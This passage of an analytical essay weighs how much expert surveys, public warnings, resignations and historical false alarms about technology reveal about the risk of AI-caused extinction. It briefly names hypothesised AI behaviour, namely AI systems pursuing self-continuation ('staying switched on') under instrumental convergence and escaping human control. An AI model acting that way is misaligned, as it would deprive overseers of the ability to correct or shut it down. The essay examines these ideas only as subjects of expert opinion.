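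These answers also predate the alarms of 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and its results are more recent but much rougher. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40 per cent wanted the most advanced AI development to slow down, and 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

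### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in 2024 a quarter of respondents answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. Suppose eleven researchers reproduce this pattern by answering 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 50 and 80 per cent. The median, which is the sixth answer, is 10, and the mean is 18.5. The two highest answers make up almost two thirds of the total. If the highest answer were 30 instead of 80, the mean would drop to 13.9 and the median would still be 10.

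The gap arises because a researcher who is sure that humanity is safe can be only 10 points below the median, while one who is sure of doom is 90 points above it. Answers in the real 2023 survey ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

The mean is the right figure for a reader who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be correct, because it gives their estimates equal weight. But it depends heavily on the highest answers, and some people say 50 per cent when they mean that they have no idea. The median is less affected by such answers, but it would not change if everyone in the top half became certain of doom. Hanania's conclusion that "the field can't agree on anything" is too strong, because three quarters of respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or more, and few people would board an aircraft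 with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. Still, the range from 1 to 25 per cent is more informative than either average.

### Could the replies come mostly from worried people?

With a response rate of 10 or 15 per cent, the people who didn't reply could have very different views. If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 2024 figure of 51 per cent would mean 34 per cent of the whole field. For the true share to be 5 per cent, they would have to have been about 20 times as likely to reply. Moderate bias could easily have doubled the median, but only an enormous bias could have produced these results if almost nobody in the field was worried.

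AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt that the bias was enormous. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid respondents and sent them reminders, so that people with no strong feelings would also take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which is too few to affect the results much. Women were less likely than men to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their absence lowered the survey's overall estimates.

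The best reply to the charge of bias is that respondents who had given AI risk little or no thought had the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent. Concern about the risk was not their reason for filling in the questionnaire. But this result also weakens the survey as evidence of danger, because it suggests that the typical answer doesn't depend on special knowledge. Grace accepts that there is little reason to think such forecasts highly reliable. She argues that they are still worth having, because many people had assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the surveys showed that this was false.

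The team also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented in the 2024 round, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it took its invitation list. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" work at those companies, so the survey may have mostly missed their part of the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it. Among those who expect a lot, some foresee enormous benefits and others enormous harm, and Grace and colleagues found that many saw a real chance of both. Of the respondents who were pessimistic on balance, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

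Self-selection can bias results far more when nobody tries to prevent it. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before the event began. Their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, three times that of the AI researchers. People who turn up to hear about AI risk are more like the signers of an open letter than like a random sample.

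### What the wording can do

AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question, and the answers were sensitive to wording. In 2023, one version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, while a broader version covered all AI-related causes. The narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one, which includes it, yet the median answer was 10 per cent for the narrow version and 5 per cent for the broad one. Each person saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but randomly chosen groups of several hundred people should not differ in this way by chance. Mentioning a loss of control seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

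The effect of wording on dates is larger still. In the 2024 round, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others, asked when every occupation could be automated, gave a date of 2098. The second event should come soon after the first, because occupations are made up of tasks. If a change of wording can move an expert forecast by 56 years, a reader should not attach much meaning to the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

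AI Impacts also discusses the suspicion that people who aren't used to probabilities say 5 per cent when they mean something tiny. A respondent who wants to say "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out" may choose 1 or 5 per cent because 0.001 per cent doesn't occur to them. This could explain some of the low answers, but it doesn't explain why a quarter of respondents chose 25 per cent or more.

The previous section showed that twenty answers from a random sample could move a reader from 5 per cent to 46 per cent, if she knew how many researchers would worry when the danger was slight. The surveys measure how many researchers do worry, but not how many would worry if the danger were slight. The history of the answers gives a hint. Between 2016 and 2023, AI went from systems that could barely hold a conversation to GPT-4, and the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people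 at every task moved from 2061 to 2047. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent at both ends of that period. The estimate may have stayed the same because researchers think, reasonably, that the danger doesn't depend on when such machines arrive. It may also be a habit, in which case many researchers would give it whether the danger was grave or slight.

### A catastrophe is not an extinction

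A second source of expert opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute surveys several times a year. In the ninth survey, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe under two scenarios. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at its start. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

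| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The last figure is a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, not of extinction. A catastrophe by this definition could kill a little over 800 million people and leave more than 7 billion alive. If one in ten such catastrophes went on to kill everybody, the risk of extinction would be 1 per cent. The figure also assumes rapid progress, so to get an overall estimate, a reader has to multiply it by her own probability of rapid progress, then add the risk from scenarios where progress is slower.

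The median AI researcher in 2024 also said 10 per cent, but the agreement is a coincidence. AI Impacts' question set no date and counted permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anybody, while the Forecasting Research Institute's question set a date and counted only deaths. A researcher could consistently answer 10 per cent to one and 1 per cent to the other.

Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for harm is lower. The same panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Some studies also count harms other than death. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, described its levels of harm in terms of financial loss and damage to infrastructure, rights and democracy, as well as physical harm. A newspaper could report either study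 as showing that experts fear an AI catastrophe, so the first thing to check is how the study defined harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that, if progress is rapid, the panel's median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent and attributes about two thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share is about 30 per cent. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is therefore about how capable AI will become, and how soon. Two experts who agree on how dangerous superhuman machines would be can still differ fivefold in their estimates because one of them doesn't expect such machines.

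### Do the worried researchers know something the others don't?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether people who worry about extinction have read too much speculation, or whether the others haven't read enough. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Two thirds were academics. About 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

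Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought that we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

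Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with it. If he is right, the warnings are stronger evidence, because the people who give them have seen evidence that others have missed. But the causation could run the other way, since researchers who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety than those who find the idea silly. Philosophers of religion are much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, but few atheists would accept that closer study of the arguments explains the difference.

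His numbers are inconclusive. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated is 0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Ten or so safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work and worry far more than the rest, could have produced a good part of that correlation. His sample is also small, and people interested in AI safety may have been keener to reply, a problem that AI Impacts worked hard to reduce.

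Part of the study tested whether learning the arguments makes people worry. Each participant read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI, and rated the same statements before and after. If learning the arguments does make people worry, those who read the warnings should have become more worried than those who read the news article. Field found only small changes and no significant difference between the groups. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and with fewer than 30 people in each group he could have missed a real effect. The result still counts slightly against his own explanation, as does the larger AI Impacts survey, in which the median answer was the same among people who had hardly thought about the subject as among everyone else.

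About 77 per cent of Field's participants, including most of the academics and industry researchers, thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought those risks were overstated. Some must have held both opinions, which are compatible because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve concern.

Judging whether AI could cause human extinction also requires knowledge of other fields. Some of the scenarios that worried researchers describe depend on biology, in which most of them have no training. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology. He thinks an attempt to automate making a deadly virus would more likely fail than succeed, because the ingredients, temperature and order of steps all have to be right.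 He is better qualified to judge that step than most of the signatories, though his opinion alone doesn't refute the warnings.

### What the signers say they meant

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed early signers of the pause letter for *Why They're Worried* (2023) and let them check and approve the account of their views. Many of the signers disliked how fast companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were competing to release new systems, and wanted the public and governments to pay attention. Extinction was not their main fear. Few of the interviewees expected the six-month pause to happen.

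People who agree to an interview may not be typical, and they may describe their own motives generously. But their accounts are consistent with the letter, which never mentioned extinction. Most signatories would have been just as likely to sign if the extinction risk were zero, as long as they thought the companies were moving too fast, so the letter's thousands of signatures are little evidence of a high extinction risk (their likelihood ratio is close to 1).

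### Are the warnings marketing?

Company leaders who warn about their own products invite suspicion. Saying that a technology might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which investors like to hear. In 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, argued that some large technology companies encourage fear of extinction because it could lead to laws that would cripple their open-source competitors.

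A warning is weaker evidence the more people would give it without believing it. Suppose, as in the previous section, that 20 per cent of people in some group would warn sincerely if the danger were grave and 5 per cent if it were slight. A sincere warning then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise a reader's estimate that the danger is grave from 5 per cent to 17. Now suppose that half of those who would not warn sincerely would warn anyway because it is good for business. The chance of a warning becomes 60 per cent if the danger is grave and 52.5 per cent if it is slight. The ratio falls to 1.14, and the reader's estimate rises only to about 6 per cent. A warning from an executive with a commercial reason to give one therefore adds almost nothing, even if he happens to be sincere. His motive leaves the reader's estimate close to the original 5 per cent, but gives her no reason to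 lower it further.

There are reasons to doubt that marketing explains much. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI model to advertise at the time. The charge also doesn't apply to the academics in the AI Impacts surveys, whose anonymous answers can't attract investors to them. Companies have an equally obvious motive to play down the danger, because frightened governments might stop them from selling their products.

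Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off that month's alarm, says that this second motive is the stronger one. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could have heard such conversations. If his account is accurate, insiders are not just pretending to worry, but they could still be wrong about the danger.

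### Warnings that cost something

Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest case of someone risking his own money to warn about AI. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, but he hadn't known that it would, so his refusal is hard to explain as marketing.

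Others have given up less, or something harder to measure. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, but at 75 he had less of his career to lose than a younger researcher would. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who left Google DeepMind after seven years, said he had turned down offers from other AI companies. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, while leading alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everybody within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. His remark must have been uncomfortable for Anthropic, but the company presents itself as more careful than its rivals, so he probably risked less than he would have elsewhere. He also said that the risk from present models was low, which makes him sound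 more like he was reporting his beliefs than selling a product.

A sacrifice proves only that the person making it is sincere. People have given up their savings and their jobs for prophecies that failed. Counting only warnings that involved a sacrifice removes insincere people from the calculation, which in the example above would bring the likelihood ratio back from 1.14 towards 4. It can't raise the ratio above the one for sincere warnings from such people.

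Newspapers also report on the researcher who resigns and ignore the thousands who stay. Suppose that the leading companies employ 5,000 researchers, and that one in a thousand would resign with a public warning in any given year even if the danger were slight. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is over 99 per cent. The fact that somebody has resigned in alarm is therefore almost no evidence of serious danger, however much that person gave up. About five resignations a year would be normal even if the danger were slight, but fifty would be alarming. It is more useful to know how many people resigned and whether they had seen something that outsiders have not.

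Several well-known people repeated the same figure within days of one another in September 2026, which makes the count harder. In the week that Hubinger gave his estimate, Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everybody within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". In December 2024 he had spoken of 10 to 20 per cent over thirty years, so he seems to have become more worried. But he endorsed the new figure as reasonable without calculating it, so a reader should not treat it as a second independent measurement.

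### The fear of looking foolish

Some motives stop people from warning. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, discusses them in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), using cold fusion as his example. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple apparatus at room temperature. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and the subject soon became a joke. Price argues that it then fell into a "reputation trap". A scientist who took cold fusion seriously risked sharing its disgrace, so hardly any did, and the lack of serious interest made the subject look even more disreputable.

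Price's argument does not require cold fusion to be real. Extreme risks from technology are likely to be new and rare, with little data, so anyone who raises one has to speculate. Scientists tend to disapprove of speculation and of people who predict doom. Wrongly accepting a warning of catastrophe usually wastes some time and money, but wrongly dismissing one could be disastrous. Price concludes that scientists' usual habit of waiting for strong evidence before taking an odd claim seriously is badly suited to such cases.

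Price's cold fusion example is weaker than his argument. A team funded by Google spent several years looking for cold fusion and reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of the effect, so the people who laughed at the idea seem to have lost nothing. Ridicule is often an easy and fairly accurate way to filter out bad ideas. Price's position also gives him an interest in having such warnings heard. But he is right that silence can be misleading.

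Suppose that, in the group where 20 per cent would worry if the danger were grave and 5 per cent if it were slight, fear of ridicule silences three quarters of the worried in either case. Then 5 per cent would warn if the danger were grave and 1.25 per cent if it were slight. A warning still has a likelihood ratio of 4, but the ratio for a researcher's silence moves from 0.84, which was mildly reassuring, to 0.96, which is almost no evidence either way. If people with flimsy reasons are the first to be put off, the few who do speak deserve more weight than before.

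The decades when few AI researchers spoke of extinction may therefore be less reassuring than they seem. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, respondents who answered in confidence gave a median probability of 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome, seven years before the heads of the leading companies signed a warning. Most of those who were worried kept it to themselves or did not think it worth mentioning.

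If fear of ridicule were still strong, anonymous estimates should be higher than public ones. A commenter on *Existential Risk from AI Survey Results*, an earlier survey of people who work on AI risk, looked for this pattern and did not find it. The comparison is rough, because the people who publish their estimates are not the people who fill in anonymous surveys. More recent figures don't show the pattern either. Hinton and Hubinger have publicly put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent or a little more, and the median anonymous estimate in 2024 was 10 per cent for a broader outcome.

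Social pressure may now even encourage researchers to warn of extinction, where it once discouraged them. In a September 2026 poll of more than 1,300 likely American voters, reported by Common Dreams, 68 per cent supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A researcher who warns of extinction today can expect interviews, allies and public sympathy. Speaking out takes less conviction than it did in 2016, so a new warning is weaker evidence than the same warning would have been then. For the same reason, a well-informed researcher who stays calm is now more reassuring.

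## How often have public alarms about technology proved true?

Mazur (2004), in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, examined 31 alarms about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. According to Resources' review of the book, he judged 18 (58 per cent) to be true and 13 to be false, meaning that later evidence showed the hazard to be absent or negligible. People who dismiss warnings about AI because they think alarms about new technology always come to nothing are therefore wrong about the history, at least for those years, although false alarms were also common.

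### The 31 alarms

Mazur, an engineer and sociologist, took his cases from someone else's collection, which makes it harder to suspect him of choosing them to suit a conclusion. In the 1970s Edward Lawless and his team identified more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public. They studied 45 in detail for *Technology and Social Shock* (1977). They meant these to be representative but didn't choose them by strict criteria, and they left out routine accidents and occupational dangers such as mine disasters. Mazur then dropped a few brief historical notes and the cases that involved no serious threat to health, such as a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine. The remaining 31 include thalidomide, DDT, asbestos, mercury in tuna, radiation from faulty televisions and injuries on synthetic turf.

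Mazur relied on later experts to decide whether an alarm had been right, rather than assessing the science himself. He generally accepted the current position of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences, even when some scientists dissented, because one can find an expert to defend almost any warning. Where the evidence was inconclusive, he went by what regulators accepted. For example, nobody knows whether very low doses of X-rays do any harm, but regulators agree that people should avoid needless exposure. He therefore counted the early warnings about X-rays as true, though a stricter judge would have left that case undecided.

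Mazur's figure of 58 per cent comes from only 31 cases. Even if those were a random sample of all such alarms, the true share could easily be anywhere between 41 and 74 per cent. The sample wasn't random, because Lawless collected alarms that had become major news stories. A reviewer in the library journal *Choice*, whom Mazur's publisher quotes, pointed out that no comparable study exists of warnings that got little attention and later proved true. Nobody has counted the obscure warnings that proved false either, so the success rate of warnings in general could be higher or lower than 58 per cent.

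Some of Lawless's cases also became public alarms only after the harm had begun. The smog at Donora, Pennsylvania, had already killed people when it became national news, and the army's release of poison gas at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah became a scandal because sheep died. It is much easier to be right about a danger that has already done damage. Warnings of extinction can only be predictions, so a success rate that includes cases like these probably overstates how likely they are to be true.

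### What the true warnings had in common

Mazur examined whether people could have told the true alarms from the false ones at the time. The best clue was the source used by the first journalist to report the alarm. An alarm was more than twice as likely to be true if it came from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution as if it came from government officials or citizen campaigners. Mazur notes that warnings about the machines shoe shops once used to X-ray customers' feet drew on well-established evidence that high doses of radiation cause cancer. The first warnings about fluoridated drinking water, by contrast, came from political activists in Wisconsin who objected to "rat poison".

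Invented figures that fit Mazur's totals show how much this clue might be worth. Suppose 15 alarms came from scientists and 12 of them were true, while 6 of the other 16 were true. Scientists would then have been the source of two thirds of the true alarms and 23 per cent of the false ones, giving a scientific source a likelihood ratio of 2.9. But if Mazur had misjudged only two alarms in each group, the true alarms could be 10 of the 15 and 8 of the 16, and the ratio would fall to 1.4. His finding is plausible, but it depends on a handful of judgements.

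Alarms were also less likely to be true if the news was already full of other health scares. This makes sense, because frightened people are quicker to believe the next story and journalists are quicker to print it. The amount of coverage made no difference. Resources quotes Mazur's finding that "hyped" warnings, which sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to publicise, were as likely to be valid as the rest. Heavy coverage of extinction warnings is therefore not a sign that the danger is real or that it is hysteria.

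The danger DDT posed to wildlife was real, although both of Mazur's clues that worked pointed to a false alarm. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* made the pesticide notorious, had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen. Her readers also remembered two recent scares, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide.

Early reports of side effects from medicines also show that good initial evidence matters. *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* followed up 47 first reports and found 35 (74 per cent) clearly correct. But 19 of the 47 had come without reasonable confirmation, such as the reaction returning when the patient took the drug again. Later work verified only seven of these. The other 12 may have been false alarms, though a lack of confirmation doesn't prove that a drug was harmless.

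### Four false alarms out of 88

The European Environment Agency had trouble finding false alarms. In 2001 it published a collection of cases in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, where governments had taken precautions against a danger that turned out not to exist, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner (2013) searched systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They read the literature, interviewed experts in universities, industry and campaign groups, and gathered 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, of which they accepted four as genuine.

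Hansen and Tickner call a case a "regulatory false positive" if regulators suspected a risk and acted on it, for instance with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took "high confidence" from a scale used in climate science, on which it starts at 67 per cent. For each case they looked first for a verdict from an international body such as the World Health Organization, then for one from a national agency, and then at research papers. The table at the end of their chapter sorts the 88 cases as follows.

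| Category | Cases | Why it was put there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | The hazard existed, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Critics had considered one danger and ignored others | Nuclear power |
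| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Fighting one danger could create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | It met both conditions | Swine flu in 1976 |

Of the four, swine flu is the most instructive about how far to trust a group of experts. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One theory was that major epidemics came every eleven years, which made 1977 a likely date. Another was that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years, and nearly sixty had passed. Scientists had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic following. President Ford called in the country's leading flu specialists, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the entire population.

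The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. They had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the disease was several times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The specialists had agreed largely because they relied on the same theories about flu, so they all made the same mistake. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer, and a British team that injected six volunteers with the virus saw only minor symptoms in four of them. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate may have been reasonable, given what scientists knew and how many people could have died.

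There was also some evidence of danger in the other three cases. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does so by a mechanism that doesn't apply to humans. American officials expected southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize, to return in 1971 and had farmers plant more of the crop. The disease returned but did much less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed. Regulators held back food irradiation after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, but later reviews found such food safe.

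The alarm about nitrites in cured meat looks more like an averted warning than a fifth false alarm, meaning that the hazard was real but did little harm because people acted on the warning. Nitrites prevent botulism, but in the 1970s scientists found that they react in the body to form chemicals that cause cancer. American regulators didn't ban them, but made bacon producers use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the reaction. Within a year, almost all bacon was free of detectable amounts of the harmful chemicals. Critics later called the episode an unfounded scare. Averted warnings are easily mistaken for false alarms because in both cases the harm never comes. To tell them apart, we have to work out what would have happened if nobody had acted.

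### Why one study found 13 and the other only four

Mazur found 13 false alarms in 31 cases, and Hansen and Tickner found four in 88. The two results don't conflict, mainly because Mazur's list contains alarms, while Hansen and Tickner's contains accusations that an alarm was false. Four out of 88 is the share of those accusations that passed a strict test. It is weak evidence of how often alarms are false, because the list leaves out alarms that nobody called false.

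Hansen and Tickner count a false alarm only if regulators acted on it, which excludes some of the clearest cases. In 1998 a British study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of the original authors withdrew their support in 2004. The false alarm did harm, because many British parents refused the vaccine. But health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner list the case as an unregulated alarm. Their rule is reasonable for finding out whether precaution leads to needless regulation, but it is the wrong rule for a reader who wants to know how often warnings are true.

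The required level of confidence matters even more. Scientists can establish fairly quickly that something is dangerous if it does enough harm, but ruling a danger out takes many years of studies. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Most reviews of mobile phones found them probably harmless over less than ten years of use but could not exclude harm from longer use, which left that alarm undecided. Hansen and Tickner also list silicone breast implants as undecided, although Mazur had written in 2004 that they do not cause degenerative disease. Mazur counts the cranberry scare as false, while Hansen and Tickner leave it undecided.

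Mazur's 31 cases include none of Hansen and Tickner's four false positives. Three are not in Lawless's collection of alarms up to 1971, and Mazur dropped the fourth, the maize disease, because it did not threaten health.

Their table allows a recount under looser definitions.

| What counts as a false alarm | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's four | 4 | 88 | 5% |
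| Those, plus alarms that led to no regulation | 15 | 88 | 17% |
| The same 15, leaving out undecided cases | 15 | 56 | 27% |
| Those, plus cases of "too narrow a definition" | 22 | 56 | 39% |
| Those, plus every undecided case | 54 | 88 | 61% |

The same 88 cases can therefore give a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent or 61 per cent. The third row seems the fairest measure of whether warnings are true, because it doesn't depend on what regulators did or on guesses about cases that science hasn't settled. Even so, its count of 15 false alarms is probably too high. Hansen and Tickner classed an alarm as unregulated if nobody acted on it, whether or not it was sound, and one of the 11 alarms in that category concerns the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The fourth row is harder to defend. A warning about one danger of a product may be false even if the product has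 another, but that group also includes nuclear power, where the risk of a major reactor accident was real.

### The people who made the lists

Most of the 88 accusations came from a few authors with strong views. The table attributes 28 of them to *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), Lieberman and Kwon's report for the American Council on Science and Health. Its introduction complains that activists, regulators and "a handful of scientists outside the scientific mainstream" had frightened the public with hypothetical risks. Hansen and Tickner accept two of the 28 accusations. Another main source was Wildavsky's *But Is It True?*, whose conclusion argues for rejecting the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a possible danger before the evidence is conclusive.

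Hansen and Tickner have the opposite sympathies. They conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", and they suggest that industry's efforts to spread doubt may explain why so many real dangers ended up on the lists. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their definition makes it hard to show that an alarm was false, which favors their conclusion. Mazur's method leaves less room for such bias because he neither collected the cases nor judged the science himself.

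Whatever one thinks of the four, the 28 real risks count against the sceptics, who had dismissed large and well-documented hazards such as global warming, the destruction of the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. A confident claim that a danger is imaginary therefore needs as much checking as a confident warning.

### Dated predictions of climate apocalypse

Those studies mostly concern ordinary hazards. In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of a climate-related apocalypse, which are closer in scale to the warnings about AI. The predictions went back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 had been wrong, according to their university's press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021).

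About 43 per cent of the 79 forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 per cent of their forecasts, compared with fewer than half for non-scientists. But forecasts that mentioned uncertainty turned up less often in online searches, so the public mostly saw the more confident ones. Some forecasters replaced a failed date with a new one. Rode and Fischbeck single out the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had called environmental collapse a near certainty, and the then Prince Charles.

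Predictions made before 2000 put the apocalypse 22 years away on average, and later ones put it 21 years away. Individual predictions varied widely, however. Only 11 of the 79 predictions date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 that failed must have been made later and put the apocalypse less than about 20 years away.

The 48 failed predictions are overwhelming evidence against forecasters who were nearly certain of the apocalypse, but very little evidence against anyone who gave it a 1 per cent chance. If each prediction had independently had a 1 per cent chance of coming true, all 48 would still have failed 62 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent each, they would all have failed about 9 per cent of the time. The predictions weren't independent, since the same people repeated themselves and drew on the same fears, so the 48 failures count for less than these figures suggest.

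The climate predictions are less affected by a problem that Rode and Fischbeck point out, which is that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure". If ecosystems had collapsed irretrievably, as Prince Charles predicted, many people would have survived to record that he was right.

Fischbeck and Rode conclude that repeated failed predictions teach the public to distrust climate science, although its basic findings are solid. Fischbeck thinks the weak step is usually the inference from a physical change to its effect on people. Seas may rise as predicted without an apocalyptic flood, because people adapt. He and Rode advise scientists to make smaller predictions with nearer dates, and so build a record that would give people reason to believe the larger ones.

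Warnings about climate change have included both a true one and many false predictions. Hansen and Tickner count global warming among the real risks, and Rode and Fischbeck found that every apocalypse predicted for a particular date had failed to happen. Both findings are right, because they concern different claims. With AI, too, the researchers who call it dangerous could easily prove right and those who expect extinction by a given date prove wrong.

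### How much of this applies to AI?

Mazur counted an alarm as true if the hazard was real, whatever its size, so his figure of 58 per cent is not a probability of extinction, or even a starting point for estimating one. Most of the hazards he studied threatened the users of one product or people living in one area, and none could have killed everybody. By his standard, a general warning that AI is hazardous would be true if AI seriously harmed a few thousand people.

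A reader can't take a likelihood ratio from these figures and apply it to her own estimate, because Lawless collected only technologies that caused alarm. Mazur's 58 per cent is therefore consistent with very different ratios. Suppose that there were 1,000 technologies people could have worried about in those years, and 40 were really hazardous. People would have raised alarms about 18 of the 40 hazardous technologies and 13 of the 960 safe ones, which gives a ratio of about 33. If there were only 100 technologies, with 40 hazardous, the ratio would be about 2. Someone who began with a 0.1 per cent estimate of extinction risk would move to 3.2 per cent in the first case and 0.2 per cent in the second.

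Scientists could also measure most of the older hazards by, for example, feeding saccharin to rats, testing tuna for mercury, or comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones, and the evidence eventually settled many of the disputes. No experiment can show how often a world with superhuman machines ends in extinction, so warnings about AI are likely to stay unresolved for longer than warnings about food additives did.

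Mazur's clues are more useful than his percentage. The extinction statement of May 2023 does poorly on the first clue because, although hundreds of scientists signed it, it was a campaign statement from an advocacy group and reported no research. The paper by Chan and colleagues on automated AI research does better because it sets out a model and cites measurements, though it supports only a claim about the speed of progress. On the second clue, the newest warnings, from autumn 2026, deserve the most suspicion because they came during a wave of alarm. The 2016 surveys of AI researchers count for more because few newspapers were looking for such stories at the time. However, Mazur's clues come from 31 cases about health, and Carson's warning would have failed both.

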